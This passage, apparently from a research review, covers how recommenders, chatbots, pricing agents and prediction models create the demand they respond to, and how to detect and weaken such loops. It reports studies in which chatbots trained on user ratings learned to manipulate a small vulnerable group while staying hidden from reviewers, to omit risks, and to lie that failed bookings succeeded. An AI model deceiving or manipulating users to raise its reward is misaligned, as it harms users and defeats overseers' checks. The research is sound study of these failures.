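| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices were worth nothing when judged by the users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' tastes, but by less, and it did so without being rewarded for later engagement.

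The penalty cut the long-run recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a commercial site would probably disagree. The higher scores in the last two columns show that the training achieved its aim, but they aren't independent evidence that users were better off, because the training was designed to raise those scores. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also discourage harmless changes, and that they chose a simulation in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive.

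A real site can't observe tastes directly, so it would have to estimate them from clicks. In the simulation, scores based on such estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but were much too high for the one that most needed correcting. A long-run recommender trained on estimated users without the penalty had an estimated total of 7.17 across the three scores, but its true total was 3.36. With the penalty, both totals were about 15.

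*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes two caps instead of a penalty, one on how far a system may shift someone's preferences in total and one on how far it may shift them in each step. It measures the shift against the preferences the person would have developed under a baseline system. The choice of baseline could matter as much as the caps, since people's tastes would develop differently with a random feed, an old recommender or no feed.

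### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A chatbot is also an allocator if its developer keeps retraining it on users' ratings. The replies are the resource, and the ratings are the demand signal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models this way, with other language models simulating the users.

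Some simulated users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it encouraged them, so it learned to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Each conversation had only one reply, so the chatbot could earn high ratings without planning ahead. The users had their harmful wishes from the start, so the chatbot didn't create them.

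Another experiment came closer to creating demand. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot's later replies more highly. During training, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The experiment covers every step, from the chatbot's action to the change in the user to the later reward. But the researchers wrote the rule that harmful choices lead to better ratings, and they describe the set-up as unrealistic.

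A chatbot can also gain by reducing demand. In a third experiment, a booking tool kept failing, and the chatbot learned to tell users that their bookings had succeeded. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then lied less, but it learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data to the training did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data.

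Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that long-run planning is safe. It also doesn't support the common expectation that longer planning makes manipulation worse.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with real users of Meta's chatbot. Users can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts, then trained two versions of the chatbot with different weights on the prediction. They randomly assigned users to one of these versions or to a version trained without the prediction.

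| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often gave a heart when a conversation was ending, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The chatbot became more cheerful, asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye for no reason.

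Because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, the extra hearts, about 280 per million messages at the higher weight, are created demand relative to the version trained without hearts. The experiment shows that training on a real demand signal can raise that signal while making the product worse on another measure. It doesn't show that people came to want anything different, since a warmer tone or a farewell could earn a heart without changing the user.

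### Agents that set prices

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGP*, describe how Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, uses a language model to set daily discounts for about 200,000 products on its Tao Factory marketplace. The model uses each product's past sales, clicks, prices and customer reviews to choose a discount for the next day. Those past sales include some that the model's own earlier discounts helped to bring about.

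The language model's training rewards long-run results. A separate program learned from more than five million past pricing decisions to estimate how each price change would affect progress towards 14-day sales targets and return on investment. The researchers then trained the language model to prefer price changes with higher estimates. They note that a product's price affects how much the site's search and recommendation systems show it later. A discount can therefore be worthwhile even if it earns little at first, because it can make the product more visible in later days. Limits on daily price changes and the reward for return on investment restrain the model, but neither is aimed at the demand it creates.

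In a randomised trial lasting more than 60 days, the value of sales in a product's first 14 days was 13.2% higher than under an older pricing program. A version of the language model that wasn't trained on later sales raised it by only 7.9%. So that training helped, but Ma and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from influencing later demand and how much from choosing better prices in general.

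The trial also compared products rather than shoppers. If someone bought a discounted desk instead of another desk on the same site, the discount diverted a sale, as a widened road diverts drivers from other roads. Total demand may therefore have grown by much less than 13.2%.

Pricing agents can also affect each other. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that competing language models can easily keep prices above the competitive level. In one pairing, an agent that could see its rival's past prices kept its own price high, and the other learned to undercut it. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win sales, then raised it again. The agents shaped the market they responded to, but mainly by influencing each other's prices rather than what buyers wanted.

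Neither study measures how much of the demand a pricing agent responds to was created by the agent itself. There is therefore still no well-documented case of the complete loop in pricing, although Alibaba's system contains all of its parts. Results for pricing may not apply to agents that dispatch vehicles or assign computing capacity.

### Managers and simple rules

Neither the loop nor the incentive to create demand is unique to AI. People have long tried to create demand, as shops do when they hold sales to attract customers. A simple rule can also create demand with no training or reward, as when a navigation service sends everyone down the same country road.

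Automation lets an allocator make many more of these decisions. Spending one minute on each of Tao Factory's 200,000 daily prices would take more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff can set limits and check a sample, but they can't consider every price. Daily decisions also give the system many chances to learn what changes demand.

An automated system can also treat each person differently. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation singled out the 2% of users who were easiest to influence, which a shop manager who sets one price for everyone can't do. Targeting so few people makes the manipulation harder to notice. A supervisor who read 20 of the chatbot's conversations at random would see no vulnerable users about two-thirds of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either.

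Human review helps only if the reviewer checks for demand that the system itself created. British road appraisals, for example, long left out the traffic that new roads generate. A manager whose bonus depends on sales has much the same incentive as a system trained to increase them, and may approve whatever raises sales.

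## How to tell created demand from demand that was already there

A prediction system can stay accurate by helping to cause the outcomes it predicts, so checking its accuracy can't reveal created demand. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a medical model can become more accurate because it harms patients.

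In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are unpleasant, doctors decide to treat only the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment was helping.

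Some invented figures show the effect on accuracy. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. A common measure of accuracy pairs each survivor with each patient who died and counts how often the model rated the survivor's chances higher, with ties counting as half. This figure rises from 60% when everyone has radiotherapy to 71% when the new policy withholds it from patients with fast-growing tumours, even though 20 more patients die.

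Accuracy can also fall because a model is doing good. If a hospital starts giving preventive drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, those people become harder to tell apart from everyone else. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in this measure means in each case:

| Before the model | With the model | If accuracy rises | If accuracy falls |
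|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only patients with a good outlook treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only if the model sorts patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same. Even then, interpreting the accuracy figure requires knowing what the hospital did before.

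Calibration is a stricter check. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has made no difference to outcomes, because either no one's treatment changed or it changed only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survive, so the check would detect a change. But if the hospital retrained the model, it would predict 20% and be calibrated again, and the poor survival would seem to be caused by the tumours rather than by the change in treatment.

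The same thing could happen with models that predict death in hospital. Fybish and Susnjak describe how a high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction.

### Choosing the baseline

To find out what a system has changed, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A bad estimate can hide the feedback loop completely, as happened in England's evaluations of new roads.

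In the early 1990s, officials told SACTRA that if induced traffic existed, new roads would carry more traffic than forecast, because the forecasts assumed no induced traffic. The roads did carry more, but the officials said the 1984 national forecast had been too low for all roads and suggested adjusting for this. SACTRA doubted the adjustment, but the data were too poor to settle the question, so it recommended a new monitoring programme.

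National Highways, which runs England's main roads, now evaluates major schemes opened since 2002 through its Post-Opening Project Evaluation (POPE) programme. Until 2024, it looked for induced traffic by comparing actual traffic with the original forecast. Goodwin reports that national forecasts from 1989 onwards systematically overestimated growth, slightly in a forecast's early years and by more later. No one applied the kind of adjustment officials had wanted when the forecasts were too low. About every two years, National Highways published a summary in which a large and growing majority of schemes showed no sign of induced traffic.

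Using a forecast as the baseline can hide the traffic that a wider road creates. In an invented example, traffic on a road starts at 100. Planners widen the road and forecast 130, but traffic reaches 120. Because this is 10 below the forecast, evaluators conclude that there was no induced traffic. Over the same years, traffic on similar roads that nobody widened rises from 100 to 105. With those roads as the baseline, the widening added 15 units of traffic.

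Later schemes were even harder to judge this way, because many of their forecasts already included some induced traffic.

Critics working for the countryside charity CPRE published the alternative comparison in 2006 and extended it in 2017. They found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. National Highways didn't reply, but it stopped publishing its claim about most schemes after 2019 and in 2024 adopted much the same method as its critics.

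The first results appeared in February 2026. At least one report, on two stretches of the M1 motorway, treats traffic growth above national and regional trends as an effect of the project. It also lowers the project's value-for-money rating from "high" to "low" on one stretch and "medium" on the other, mainly because journeys were slower than forecast. But the report doesn't calculate how much induced traffic contributed to this, and its data end in 2022, when the pandemic was still affecting travel. Goodwin recommends recalculating induced traffic for every scheme in the programme.

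Comparison roads can also set the baseline too low. In the invented case, suppose the unwidened road would have reached 108 but lost 3 units of traffic to its wider neighbour. The true baseline is then 108, so the widening brought 12 units to the road, not 15. Three of those came from the neighbour, which leaves 9 units of induced traffic. Regional averages can set the baseline too high if they include other widened roads, because induced traffic on those roads raises the average. And if planners widen roads they expect to become busier, some of the difference would have appeared without the widening.

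### Changing the allocation at random

An allocator can avoid this last problem by choosing at random where to add supply. Suppose a bus company adds 10% more capacity to randomly chosen routes, and use of those routes rises by 6% compared with the others. The elasticity is log(1.06)/log(1.10), or about 0.61.

The company can use this figure to predict where a loop would end. If it starts with a 20% shortage and keeps setting capacity equal to use, capacity settles at 1.2^(1/(1 − 0.61)) times its starting level, an increase of about 60%. A 20% increase would have been enough if passengers hadn't responded to the added capacity, so a quarter of the final use is created demand.

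The prediction is very sensitive to errors in the measurement, particularly when elasticity is high:

| Rise in use after 10% more capacity | Elasticity | Final capacity, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.41 | 1.36 |
| 6% | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 8% | 0.81 | 2.58 |
| 10% | 1 | never settles |

A margin of error of two percentage points either way would be respectable in a trial of this kind, but here the low end implies a modest expansion and the high end implies one that more than doubles the service. Stopping the trial too early could matter even more. If the 6% rise was measured in the first year and doubled by the fifth, as SACTRA thought induced traffic might, it would reach 12% and the loop would never settle.

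The company also needs to count passengers on the routes it didn't expand. If passengers switched from those routes to the expanded ones, the trial will overstate the response, as it would for the two roads.

### Why A/B tests can miss the loop

Websites often run A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a new version of the site and the rest the old one, then compare the two groups. The aim is to learn how the site would perform if everyone had the new version rather than the old. The comparison shows this only if neither group affects the other, and recommenders often break this condition because both versions train on the same pool of data.

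Suppose a site tests a recommender that promotes new videos by giving it to some users while the rest keep the old one. If all users had the new recommender, viewing would rise from 100 minutes a week to 120. During the test, users with the new recommender click on the best new videos. The old recommender trains on those clicks and starts recommending the same videos to its own users. Viewing might reach 117 minutes with the new recommender and 112 with the old one. The test would then show a gain of 5 minutes, when the full effect is 20.

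Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this symbiosis bias. They argue that a test should measure the loop between a recommender and its own users but block the loop between the two recommenders. They also looked for the bias on a large commercial platform that had promoted recent content in a random quarter of countries. Among the other countries, consumption of recent content rose more where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the treated countries. Leakage through shared data would produce this correlation, though Brennan and colleagues say it isn't rigorous proof.

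Shared data can even make the worse system look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) compares algorithms that differ in how much they explore, meaning how often they try options that don't currently look best. Suppose users click on video A 50% of the time and would click on video B 60% of the time, but the first few people to see B happened to skip it. A "greedy" recommender always shows the video with the better record, so on its own it shows A forever. An exploring recommender picks at random 10% of the time and soon collects enough data to show that B is better.

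| Recommender | Click rate on its own | Click rate in an A/B test with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50% | 60% |
| Exploring | 59.5% | 59.5% |

In the test, the greedy recommender benefits from the other's discovery without exploring itself. The company picks the greedy one, and then nothing corrects its mistakes when the next videos arrive. Li and colleagues prove that the test ranks the worse algorithm higher when that algorithm explores too little, but still ranks the two correctly when it explores too much.

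They also suggest watching average performance across the whole site as a company increases the winning algorithm's share of users, which companies often do in steps. If the average falls, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm.

The obvious remedy is to train each recommender only on data from its own users, but this gives each one less data, which may hurt the one with fewer users more. A company can avoid that imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. It can also divide the videos between the groups, although each recommender then has fewer videos to recommend. In one set of Brennan and colleagues' simulations, dividing both users and items removed the most bias. Assigning similar users to the same recommender removed the least, but it didn't add bias from smaller datasets.

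*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes keeping the data together, estimating how likely each record is to have come from each group, and weighting the training data accordingly. Brennan and colleagues point out that these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

None of these methods recreates effects that appear only when a system reaches most users. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that video makers respond to the recommender most people use, so a small test of a new one won't show what they would make if most people used it. Some videos may also need a large audience to go viral. A small test can therefore miss created demand even if the two groups share no data.

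### Switching on, off and back

A company can avoid splitting its users by running a switchback experiment, which alternates everyone between two versions. This works well when people respond quickly and the effects fade quickly. Otherwise, as Li and colleagues note, someone might see a product under one recommender and buy it under the next. Outside conditions can also change between periods, such as when rain increases umbrella sales.

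When users respond slowly, a test can miss most of the effect. Suppose a new recommender would eventually add 10 minutes to daily viewing, but viewing moves only a fifth of the remaining way towards its new level each week. If the site alternates weekly between the old and new recommenders, viewing eventually swings between about 4.4 and 5.6 minutes above its original level. The two versions appear to differ by 1.1 minutes, a ninth of the true effect.

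Longer periods would help, but an effect may not fade at all. On X, switching the algorithm on changed people's views while switching it off did little, so a researcher who tested only switching it off would have missed the influence. It is best to test both directions and, if possible, to switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people.

The recommender may also keep what it learned during the test, as in the bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied. For a clean comparison, a site should exclude people's responses to the test from later training, or save a copy of the original model and restore it.

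### Predictions that nobody acts on

An allocator can also make a second set of predictions and withhold them. Jabri used this idea to compare the boxes that PredPol sent to officers with boxes it had chosen but never sent. If places in the two sets are otherwise alike, later differences in their records come from the patrols.

This method requires a complete log of both sets, and nobody who makes decisions may see the secret one. The two sets should also be produced the same way, or at least have comparable predicted risks. An allocator can do this by drawing up one list and withholding a random part of it.

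Secret predictions usually rely on the same past data as the public ones. If years of patrols have filled one district's records, both sets will favour that district. The comparison therefore shows what today's patrols add, but not how far earlier patrols shaped the predictions.

### Signals the allocator cannot move

A separate measurement can help identify which channel is operating. If a police department increases patrols in randomly chosen districts, it can compare its records with a survey that asks residents which crimes they have suffered.

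| Police records | Victim survey | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | No change | Patrols record more of the same crime |
| Rise | Rise | Crime has increased |
| No change | Fall | Patrols prevent crime but record more of what remains |

A department that looked only at its records would see no effect in the last case, although the patrols had achieved their purpose.

The survey must measure the same thing as the records, and it can't do this for drug offences, which often have no victim to interview. Surveys are also imprecise in small areas. If 10% of residents have been victims and the survey reaches 200 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the survey could easily miss a rise to 12%.

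The equivalent for a recommender is to show viewers a random set of videos. Their responses can show that they have changed, but the site still needs a comparison group to find out whether its recommendations caused the change.

### Testing for drift caused by the model

Companies often learn too late whether a prediction was right. A music service, for example, may wait months to see whether a subscriber leaves. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that engineers therefore watch for changes in the model's input data, but they can't tell from these changes alone what caused them.

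Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a test called CheckerBoard to find the source of a change in demand. For example, a bank might suspect that its approvals attract more applicants of the same kind. To test this, it divides applicants into income bands and approves alternate bands, ignoring its usual model. After 1,000 applications, it switches to approving the bands it had been refusing and refusing the others. If approvals attract similar people, applications should grow in whichever bands the bank is approving. A recession or a rise in wages would be unlikely to change applications in the same pattern.

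In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test usually detected strong feedback but often missed weak feedback. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider these results promising, but they had set the statistical test at the 1% level, so the false alarm rate should have been much lower.

A standard detector that checks for rising errors found nothing in any of the simulations, because the feedback didn't make the model less accurate. Another standard detector, which monitors the input data, picked up all but the weakest feedback when it ran alongside a model that caused feedback. It was more sensitive than CheckerBoard in those runs, but it can't tell feedback caused by the model from outside change.

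CheckerBoard also has trouble when outside conditions change faster than the bank swaps the bands, or when one outcome is very rare. It failed completely on credit card records where the rarer class made up only 0.17% of cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to these records because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback.

A more basic limit is that the test detects change. Once a system has settled, its data stop drifting, so the test may detect nothing even if much of the demand is created. The bank would have to run the test early, before its usual model had taken full effect. It would also have to refuse people who would repay and lend to people who wouldn't. A hospital running the test would have to deliberately give patients wrong predictions.

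### Learning from past predictions

An allocator can sometimes estimate its influence from records it already has. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) study when this is possible in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. The records must include each prediction as well as the person's characteristics and the outcome, but many organisations keep only the characteristics and outcomes.

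Even complete records may not show how much demand an allocator created. Suppose a site scores each user's past interest in football as x and predicts that they will watch 4x minutes of football. It promotes football more to users with higher predictions. Without promotion, users would watch 2x minutes, and promotion adds half a minute for every minute predicted. Total viewing is then 2x + 0.5 × 4x, or 4x, as predicted. The records would look the same if promotion had no effect and users would have watched 4x minutes anyway.

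To tell the two apart, the site could add two minutes to the prediction for some randomly chosen users and change nothing else. If they watched one minute more on average than other users, the site could conclude that each predicted minute adds half a minute of viewing. Half of all football viewing would then be created demand, meaning that it would not happen if the site predicted zero for everyone.

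This last step assumes that the effect stays the same down to zero, but the experiment changed predictions by only two minutes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that conclusions become less reliable the further a new model's predictions are from those in the records. They recommend using the method for small updates.

They also found two methods that work without randomness. If the site promotes football only to people predicted to watch more than 30 minutes, it can compare users just above and just below that cut-off. These users should have nearly the same interest in football, so a sudden jump in viewing probably comes from the promotion. The other method relies on the model being more complicated than the behaviour it predicts. If viewing rises in a straight line with interest but the model's predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the outcomes must come from the predictions.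 But if people's own behaviour also follows a curve, the site would wrongly attribute that curve to its predictions.

The researchers tested these ideas on American census data with simulated feedback. Including past predictions improved their forecasts of what would happen under a new model when one of the conditions held, but made the forecasts worse when none did. The method also assumes that predictions don't alter the characteristics in the records. That assumption fits a recommender poorly, because what users watch now is later recorded as past interest.

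### Measuring a platform's power to steer

Outsiders rarely have a platform's records, but they can sometimes measure how strongly it could influence its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

P = the largest value, over all actions f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

where z(u) is user u's data under the firm's current conduct and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm did f instead. Nobody can test every possible action, but nobody needs to. Since P is a maximum, the measured effect of any single action gives a lower limit. The definition also bears on incentives, because Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little of this power can gain little accuracy by steering people.

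Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines without their cooperation. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results of about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, moving the first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When adverts or shopping boxes were also present, the loss reached 66%.

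The experiment was relevant to a European case in which Google was fined €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals'. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner roughly estimate how much such conduct could affect a rival site's traffic. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come through Google, and that 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. They also reduce the 66% loss by a fifth, because the effect is probably smaller in second place. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

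Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this a conservative lower limit, but it depends on assumed traffic shares and on a small group of volunteers. It also assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's, which is reasonable for a single search but less so over months in which the search engine may retrain on those clicks.

Being able to steer demand is also different from creating it. The 30% is how much Google could shift, whether or not it does. A shopper may buy the same kettle whether they click on Google's service or a rival's. To learn whether the new layout had made people shop more, researchers would have to track shoppers' purchases across all sites, just as they have to count traffic across a whole road network.

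## Design changes that weaken the loop

When an allocator is creating demand, its operators can change what it counts, how it gathers data, what its training rewards, how it updates, or how people respond to extra supply. The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Companies have tested survey signals on millions of users, but researchers have tried some of the other methods only in small simulations.

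### Counting something else

A video site can ask viewers what they thought of a video instead of inferring it from clicks. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions, about how well a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta trained a small model to predict the answers and used its predictions to move videos up or down the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

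The main drawback of satisfaction surveys is that few people answer them. At Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, a satisfaction question appears on about 0.5% of video views and viewers answer fewer than 2% of those, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes training a separate part of the ranking model on these answers so that the far more numerous clicks would not outweigh them. In a seven-day live test in two settings, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both.

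Both tests suggest that a site can use surveys without losing viewers, but neither measured whether the feedback loop had weakened. The recommender still chooses which videos people rate, and viewers whose tastes it has changed will answer according to their new tastes. Once a site trains on the answers, it also has a reason to change people so that they give higher ratings. A survey can separate what people like from what they click, but an independent check on the loop needs answers that the site never trains on, ideally from a fixed panel of people who don't use the recommender and rate the same videos each time.

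Panels are hard to maintain. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports that POPROX, a news recommender built for research, had very low engagement with its weekly surveys, and that its operators were considering whether to offer incentives. For a police department, the equivalent is a victimisation survey. Measuring a rate of about 10% to within one percentage point would take roughly 3,500 interviews in each district.

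An allocator can also learn from demand that people express without prompting, such as residents' reports of crimes that no patrol discovered. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) tried this on a service that suggests questions for users to ask. The new system learned from questions that users had typed themselves as well as from clicks on its suggestions. In a live test, the number of different questions it suggested rose by 30.65%, and the share of users who used the suggestions rose by 0.54%. The researchers take the greater variety as a sign of a weaker loop, but this evidence is only indirect because earlier suggestions may influence what people type.

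### Exploring at random

An allocator that always follows its predictions collects no data on the places or people it passes over. Exploration provides this data by allocating a share of the resource at random. It also lets analysts correct police records for the probability that a patrol was sent.

Suppose a program sends officers to 20 of a city's 1,000 boxes each shift, and the department fills two of those 20 places with boxes drawn at random from the whole city. Each box then gets a random visit about once in 500 shifts, or every five and a half months at three shifts a day. The department would learn about any single box very slowly, so it would have to pool the results over larger areas.

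The loss of protection might be small. Jabri estimated that sending 1,000 boxes to officers prevented about 2.9 serious crimes. Even if random patrols prevented none, diverting two patrols a shift would allow only about three more serious crimes in 500 shifts. But this estimate comes from one American jurisdiction, and it leaves out the burden on residents. Officers sent to a street at random may still stop people there.

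*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) notes that exploration can seem repugnant when it harms someone today for the possible benefit of hypothetical people later. But an allocator that never explores may never correct its mistakes, which can also be unfair, and the paper gives predictive policing as an example. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) adds that exploration may burden some groups more than others.

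A hospital can explore without withholding treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores. The aspirin lowers their risk, so a model retrained on the results would underestimate the risk to similar women who go untreated. To prevent this, a hospital could calculate no score for a randomly chosen hold-out set of women and train the next version only on them. Their doctors could still prescribe aspirin on other grounds. Training on women who had a score but no aspirin wouldn't work as well, because doctors usually had a reason for not treating them.

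The women in the hold-out set are worse off, since their doctors have less information about who needs aspirin. A small set exposes fewer women to this harm but produces a worse model for everyone else. Suppose a hospital group has 10,000 patients, and each patient without a score loses one unit of health. If the score is trained on n patients, its errors make every other patient lose 100/n units.

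| Patients held out | Their total loss | Everyone else's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,100 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total loss from repeated updates need grow no faster than the population to the power 2/3. A population 1,000 times larger would lose about 100 times as much, or a tenth as much per person. The loss would grow in proportion to the population if a hospital either never updated the score or retrained it on patients whose treatment the score had influenced. They offer proofs and numerical examples, but no trial with patients.

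*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose a hold-out set, the patients who go without a score. A random sample gives the most representative data, but asking for consent would probably make it less representative, because some kinds of patient are more likely to agree. Choosing whole hospitals gives patients in the same hospital the same standard of care, but makes that standard depend on where they live. Volunteers have agreed to go without a score, but they are seldom typical. The researchers argue that hold-out sets are generally necessary, but that even a volunteer's consent would not justify one if going without a score could cause serious harm.

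Agencies can also vary the odds of receiving help. In *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (2024), Wilder and Welle propose lotteries that give needier people a better chance of a service while leaving enough randomness to measure its effect. An equally precise estimate takes about 2.8 times as many people if everyone in a group has a 90% chance of the service instead of a 50% chance. Tests on data from social services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggest that well-designed lotteries can greatly reduce the conflict between helping the neediest people and learning how well a service works.

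An adaptive trial shifts people towards the better option as results come in, so fewer of them receive the worse one. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) simulated such a trial for a programme offering public defenders' clients help with transport. In the simulation, participants did better than they would have in an ordinary randomised trial.

Exploration can also strengthen a loop, because better data make an allocator more effective at whatever it optimizes for. Luo and colleagues describe the bedtime reminders, which led people to watch more, as forced exploration.

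### Giving no credit for changed tastes

A path-specific objective changes what the training rewards. It gives a system no credit for reward that it gains by influencing people. An ordinary planner values an action a by the reward that follows, U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the taste the user will have after that action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, replace this with

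U(a, Z(ā))

where Z(ā) is the taste the user would have had after some default action, ā.

For the woman whose interest in football grew after a single football video, an ordinary planner chooses football and predicts 6.7 clicks over ten days. A planner that uses her current tastes as the default predicts only 4 clicks for football and 5 for cooking, so it shows her cooking. The site gets about a quarter fewer clicks. If a friend later gets her interested in football, the system can respond to her new taste because it did not cause the change.

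A path-specific objective removes the reward for shifting users' preferences but, unlike a penalty, does not discourage the shift itself, so preferences can still change as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested such an objective on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had used. It slowed but did not stop the change in users' tastes, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Tastes changed somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

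Farquhar and colleagues also note that if the articles that interest someone most happen to radicalise them, a recommender that optimises only for their present interests will still radicalise them. The method is safest for tastes or beliefs that are hard to change by accident, but it is difficult to prove that a particular taste or belief is hard to change.

The system also needs an estimate of Z(ā), the taste that would have developed under the default. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the full effect, because a person can't watch a month of football and still have the tastes of someone who watched none. Designers must rely on a simulator or on assumptions about how tastes change. They must also decide which user traits to protect from the system's influence. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but let the system build users' loyalty.

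### Minimising performative risk directly

Miller and colleagues propose an alternative to ordinary retraining. The allocator deploys several models, estimates how deployment changes the data, and then chooses the model with the lowest predicted performative risk.

This would save the bus route on which every round of retraining led to another cut. Suppose the operator tries a full timetable, θ = 1, and then a three-quarters timetable, θ = 0.75. Fares per unit of service are 0.75 and 0.5625, so the operator can infer that they equal 0.75θ. Running costs are θ²/2, which makes profit

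0.75θ² − θ²/2 = 0.25θ²

This is highest at full service, so the operator keeps all the buses. To find this out, the operator has to run worse service for a while.

The method is harder to apply to a model with thousands of parameters. Miller and colleagues prove that there is a single lowest point if the feedback is less than half the level at which retraining may stop settling, and if certain other conditions hold. They also prove that stronger feedback can be manageable if the data shift in a simple linear way. The method's value for live allocators is uncertain because its estimate may be badly wrong if people respond differently to models outside the range the allocator has tried.

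A more basic problem is that a model can achieve low performative risk by making people predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's risk into its loss on current data, which the allocator can reduce by learning, and the change in loss that comes from steering people. In the coin example about football fans, the optimal model's whole improvement over the stable one comes from steering. On the stable model's data, the optimal model would have a higher loss (0.1944 against 0.1875), but using it changes viewers' behaviour and lowers its loss by 0.0111, to 0.1833.

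Hardt and colleagues suggest that a video platform could also steer video creators. If it rewarded them for making the same kind of video every time, their audiences would become easier to predict, whether or not viewers wanted more variety.

The remedy is to choose an objective that measures the result people want. The bus operator kept its passengers because its loss function measured profit instead of forecast error, although profit leaves out some of the benefit to passengers. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) proves that, in a restricted setting, one predictor can support the best decisions for many competing objectives. An agency in that setting could change its aims without building a new predictor, but someone would still have to choose them.

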